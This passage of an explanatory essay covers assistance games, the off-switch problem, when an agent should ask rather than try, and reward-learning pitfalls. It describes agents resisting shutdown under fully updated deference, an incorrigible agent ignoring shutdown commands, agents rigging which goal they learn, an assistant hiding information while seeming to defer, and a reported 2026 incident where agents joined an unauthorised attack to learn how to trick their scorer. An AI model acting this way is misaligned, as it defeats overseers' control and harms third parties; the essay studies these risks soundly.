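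- *To make her decision easier.* The human must choose between two settings, one of which is worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. With the error formula at β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The manual makes her more careless when the difference is only 1, and this outweighs her greater care when it is 7.

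When the assistant removes incompatible versions from a list, the human learns something useful if she knows that it does this. Emmons and colleagues prove that when we consider an assistant's whole policy, some optimal policy never makes the human less informed. But that policy may require the two to use an unnatural code. In the example with two computers, they could agree that choosing the first or second machine signals her general preference, and she would then follow that code even if she liked the other machine more.

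If the assistant has no private information, or can tell the human everything without penalty and she understands it, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant hides nothing. This assumes that she responds optimally, so it does not cover the case of the manual.

In a simulation, a human chose among five products after seeing one of each product's two attributes. The assistant could see the other attribute of some products, and could hide attributes the human would otherwise have seen. When the assistant had no private information, hiding attributes reduced the reward. The more private information it had, the more worthwhile hiding became. When the human's choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding as much as it could, in effect making the choice for her. She still picked the product, so a record of who made the final decision would make it look as if the assistant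 always deferred.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the overseer's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has pressed this objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out.

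Suppose an agent thinks that one of three reward functions is correct. It starts to pursue the first, and people reach for the off switch. The agent concludes that the first is wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each. An outcome that scores 1 under either of these two scores 0 under the other, and a mix of the two outcomes scores 0.5 under both. Without the agent, people would score 0.7 under whichever reward function is correct.

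| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guesses between the two functions | 0.5 |
| Pursues a mixture of both | 0.5 |
| Lets people shut it down | 0.7 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is correct, then pursues it | 1 |

The agent should resist shutdown if it has the last option and accept it otherwise, even though people are less capable than it is. An agent that can foresee learning more later has this reason to resist now, before it has learned anything.

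Making the correct function impossible to discover would not keep the agent deferential. The agent accepts shutdown only because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the correct function, which means it can also learn about that function by watching them. If no observation could show which function was correct, the agent would maximise the average of the remaining functions, as though that average were its fixed goal.

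Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a reply from Russell. The post's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about their colour. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its prior had ruled out everything else. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the agent has reason to ask permission for it too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

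Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on something far from human values.

If the true reward is among the agent's hypotheses and its beliefs are well calibrated, an agent that expects to serve people better by staying on is usually right, and shutting it down would then be a mistake by people's own standards. Defenders of reward uncertainty can therefore attribute the problem to misspecification and to the difficulty of keeping an agent's beliefs accurate while developers compete to make it more capable.

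That defence assumes the agent learns the right values, but people wanted an off switch largely in case it learned the wrong ones. Reward uncertainty can still give the agent a reason to defer while it has a lot left to learn and people are its best source. That reason disappears once the agent has used all the evidence it can get, even if it has reached the wrong answer. Russell argued that a small error need not matter, because if the agent's final reward function gave people 99.9% of the best achievable result, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

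An error in its reward function can make an agent stop deferring while it is still uncertain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows what the risky action is worth. In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error that makes it think the −50 is +54. This faulty agent is still uncertain what the risky action is worth, but prefers it either way. Nothing the human says about its worth can change the agent's choice, so her instructions have no value to the agent and it ignores a command to shut down.

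The faulty agent meets the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, no set of instructions gives the human a positive expected reward. If designers instead force the agent to obey shutdown commands, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it heads for the risky one, which gives her an average reward of 0.9.

Even a forced shutdown fails if the agent can avoid the place where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down would make the agent shut down even when the agent was working properly. If the reward equals what the agent expects from continuing, a slight advantage to avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so, and a slight disadvantage is enough to stop it. Carey argues for seeking systems whose obedience depends on something much easier to check than an entire prior and reward function, such as one small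 module that engineers have verified.

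## When a learner tries an option instead of asking about it

An agent that is unsure about an option can try it or ask someone who already knows. It may learn the same thing either way, but the two methods have different drawbacks.

In the +1/−1 example, trying the unfamiliar option once and dropping it if it is bad is worth 0.4T − 0.6 over T rounds. Suppose the agent can instead pay c before the first round to ask an overseer who is always right. With probability 0.4, the overseer says the option is good and the agent collects T. Otherwise the agent plays safe and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth

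0.4T − c.

Asking is better than trying exactly when c is below 0.6, the expected harm of the first trial, which loses 1 with probability 0.6. The number of rounds cancels out because the agent uses the truth equally well however it learned it. In the last round, though, trying is worse than playing safe, so the agent should ask only if c is below 0.4.

### When the answer may be wrong

Now suppose the overseer's answer is wrong 10% of the time, whether the option is good or bad. The agent takes the option after a "yes", drops it if it turns out to be bad, and chooses the safe alternative after a "no".

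| Option | Answer | Probability | Total reward before paying c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Yes" | 0.36 | T |
| Good | "No" | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bad | "Yes" | 0.06 | −1 |
| Bad | "No" | 0.54 | 0 |

Following the answer is worth 0.36T − 0.06 − c. This is more than 0.4T − 0.6, the value of trying, when

c < 0.54 − 0.04T.

The 0.54 is the expected harm that correct warnings prevent, and the 0.04T is the expected reward lost to mistaken warnings. Only the second term grows with T, because a correct warning saves the agent one bad round, while a mistaken one keeps it from a good option for all T rounds. An answer is therefore worth 0.46 in reward when the agent has two rounds left, but only 0.14 when it has ten.

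When T is 14 or more, the agent should try the option even after a "no". That answer lowers the probability that the option is good from 40% to 0.04/0.58, or 6.9%, but with 14 rounds left, any probability above 1/15, or 6.7%, justifies a trial. Since the agent will try the option whatever the overseer says, it gains nothing by asking, even if asking carries no penalty. If asking commits the agent to obeying the answer, as waiting does in the off-switch game, the agent has a reason not to ask. Over 20 rounds, asking without penalty and obeying the answer is worth 7.14, while trying the option without asking is worth 7.4.

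These figures assume the agent is right that 40% of such options are good. If only 5% are, overruling a "no" is worthwhile only when more than 171 rounds remain, but an agent that wrongly believes the figure is 40% will do it with as few as 14 left.

### When a mistake costs more

If a bad first trial costs L instead of 1, trying is worth 0.4T − 0.6L. A perfect answer is then better than a trial when c is below 0.6L. With answers that are wrong 10% of the time, trying after a "no" pays when 0.04T is greater than 0.54L, which means

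T > 13.5L.

For a loss of 100, the agent should respect a "no" unless it has more than 1,350 rounds left. More reliable answers raise this threshold quickly. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold is 148.5L, or 14,850 rounds for the same loss.

The question is also worthless when the agent has too few rounds left. After a "yes", there is still a one in seven chance that the option is bad, so when T is below L/6 the agent should play safe whatever the answer. The table shows how much an answer is worth when L is 100 and 10% of answers are wrong.

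| Rounds left | Best choice without asking | Most the agent should pay to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Play safe | 0 |
| 100 | Play safe | 30 |
| 150 | Either | 48 |
| 500 | Try | 34 |
| 1,000 | Try | 14 |
| 1,400 | Try | 0 |

An answer is worth most when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between trying the option and leaving it alone.

If a bad trial leads into a trap where the agent loses 1 in every remaining round, trying after a "no" is worth (0.04 − 0.54)T, which is negative for a run of any length. Following the answer is worth 0.3T − c, so the agent should be willing to give up more reward to ask when it has more rounds ahead.

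With a frozen reward model, the agent learns nothing about the true reward from trying an option, but a perfect answer is still worth 0.4T − c.

Trying an option is therefore better than asking about it when the agent has a long time to use what it learns, mistakes do little harm or can be undone, answers are hard to get or unreliable, and the outcome reveals the reward. Asking is better when a mistake would be large or permanent and a reliable answer is easy to get, or when the agent couldn't tell from the outcome whether it had made a mistake.

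### Assistants that weigh up a question

Some recent language-model assistants make this comparison before interrupting a user. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates how likely the user is to want various things and simulates possible answers to a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user.

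A common alternative is to ask whenever the assistant's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this ignores how much a correct answer is worth. One test of the method combined an animal guessing game, where a correct answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was worth 10. If the assistant is 80% sure in both cases and a question would remove all doubt, asking raises the expected reward by 0.2 in the game and 2 in the diagnosis. If the penalty for asking is 0.5, the assistant should ask only in the diagnosis. Across four tasks and a range of penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

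An assistant can also treat its first action as a trial and let the user correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that compares this with asking first, and tested it on ambiguous factual questions. When its first answer was final, a version using a small language model asked between two and six questions on average, depending on how much reading and writing the user would tolerate. When users could correct it, it needed two to four questions and corrections combined, and its answers were slightly better. The other methods asked more questions in this setting, even though corrections had made asking less necessary.

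The users in that experiment were simulated, and real people may give less useful corrections. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave language models planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, and withheld facts that only a human operator knew. After a wrong plan, 43% of the replies from human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% from an ordinary simulated operator. Trial and error still helped. On 22 tasks with human operators, the share of one model's plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 33% to 8% after up to two revisions. Revising would be harder once a plan was under way, for example after a dispatcher had sent out the vans.

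Tang and colleagues also found that models that could plan well were poor at judging which questions were worth asking. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles, and the best plan changes if the first vehicle has to return early but not if the second one does. Across 43 tasks, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. The best model's first plans had an average loss of 0.03 when it was told everything and 0.60 when it had to ask, on a scale where 1 means the plan is unusable.

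Both methods for estimating the value of a question account for only the next answer, so the assistant can stop asking too early when it would take several answers to change its choice.

### Paying to see the reward

Sometimes trying an option is informative only if someone also scores the result. In a clinical trial, for instance, measuring how a patient responded may require an expensive test. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit agent that earns a reward every round but must give up an amount c to see it.

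This agent cannot use optimism or Thompson sampling to decide when to look at the result of its choice. Whatever the true rewards are, choosing an option and looking at the result earns c less than choosing the same option without looking, so an agent that picks the action with the highest plausible total reward will never look.

Detecting small differences between options also sacrifices a lot of reward when each observation subtracts a fixed amount c. Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse option loses Δ on average, so the comparison loses about 1/Δ in total. Here each observation loses c however small Δ is, so the total is about c/Δ². An agent that settles on the wrong option without checking loses ΔT over T rounds.

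The hardest gap is the one at which checking and not checking add about the same regret. In the ordinary bandit with T rounds, that gap is Δ = T^(−1/2), and regret is about T^(1/2). When each check adds a fixed amount of regret, the hardest gap is about T^(−1/3), and regret grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to observe for some number of rounds and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't observe learns nothing, so in the next round it faces the same decision with less time left to use the information. Under their rule, the agent estimates how many observations it would take to change which option it prefers, and observes only if the combined cost of those observations is low enough compared with the expected regret of committing to its current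 choice. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat the same problem as planning over beliefs, so that a decision to observe can take later observations into account.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how an optimistic agent can get stuck. The agent is in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. It always receives the reward for a coin it takes, but sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which gives a negative reward. The agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the closer one. It does not see the reward and has no reason to lower its estimate, so it takes the small coin every time.

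Parisi and colleagues avoid this by separating exploration from the agent's reward estimates. The agent occasionally heads for whatever action it has tried least in a given state, so it sooner or later pushes the button. They prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if every reward is visible under some circumstances.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) combines optimism with pessimism to handle rewards that the agent may never be able to see. The agent adds a bonus to rewards it has seen but is still unsure about, and assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. Pessimism alone might stop it from looking for rewards that are merely hard to observe, so it also spends some of its time trying to see them. If an option could lead to either a treasure chest or a snake, and the agent can never see which,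 it eventually avoids that option, even if the treasure is there.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how long the agent takes to perform nearly as well as possible under these worst-case assumptions. Their agent observes either the true reward or nothing, so it can always detect when a reward is missing. An agent with a frozen reward model always receives a number, so it would need some other sign that the number is not the true reward. Looking for hidden rewards also requires trying actions, which is dangerous if one of them leads to a trap.

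### Asking about imagined behaviour

A person can often judge an action from a description or a video, before the agent has taken it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST. The agent first learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions. It then generates imagined sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of reward models learns from the labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

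The program looks for four kinds of sequence:

- ones on which the reward models disagree most
- ones with the highest predicted reward
- ones with the lowest predicted reward
- ones unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

An optimistic agent would seek out the first two in the real world. Here the same search is useful because it finds behaviour that the reward models may score too highly, and the person can correct those scores before the agent acts on them.

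In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. ReQueST's reward models identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about places they had visited in training learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues chose the starting points to create this difference. A program that knew the true rewards supplied the labels.

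*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the method with real people. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the simulated environment so that the agent could learn to predict it. People spent another ten hours labelling videos of imagined behaviour by drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

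This approach produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring, and removing those recordings from the training data made little difference to the finished agent's safety. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

Nearly all the human effort went into teaching the agent how its world worked, and it could reuse that knowledge for other tasks. But people can judge only what the agent predicts. If the agent has never learned that thin ice breaks, its predicted video will show it crossing a frozen pond safely, and a person watching may label the crossing good.

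### When asking changes the goal

So far, answers have given the agent evidence about a reward that its questions don't change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), examines what happens when the answer determines the agent's goal. In their example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends, and finds it easier to earn rewards as a banker than as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

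The researchers turned this into a small grid with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. If the agent's goal is banking, the money is worth 10, and if its goal is medicine, the stethoscope is worth 1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks someone, it gives each goal a weight of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with one that always pursued the goal she would name.

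| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Value by its own measure | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
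| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but has to hear it before banking becomes its goal. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under either goal. In the second case, the agent avoids asking because the answer would leave it with a goal that yields a reward of only 1. Good's theorem does not apply here because asking changes what counts as a good result.

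Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with, as in the first two cases. In the third case, both goals are equally likely whichever parent the agent asks, so it cannot favour one, but it can still choose an easier but less reliable source. The process is uninfluenceable only in the fourth case, meaning the goal depends entirely on facts the agent cannot change, and questions only reveal those facts.

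Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to pursue whatever goal people write down in an hour could write down a goal of its own. If it must instead pursue the goal people would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with what is written. The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

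### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents did not know exactly how an automatic scorer would judge them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

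In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that these agents' most common reason for joining was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The investigators inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, and much of their analysis relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The incident illustrates why L has to include harm to others, but it doesn't test the calculations above, and there is no reason to think the agents were weighing expected rewards this way. If a bad trial causes a loss of 1 for the agent and 100 for other people, an agent that counts only its own loss will try the option with two rounds left. An agent that counts both losses should try it without asking only if at least 152 rounds are left.
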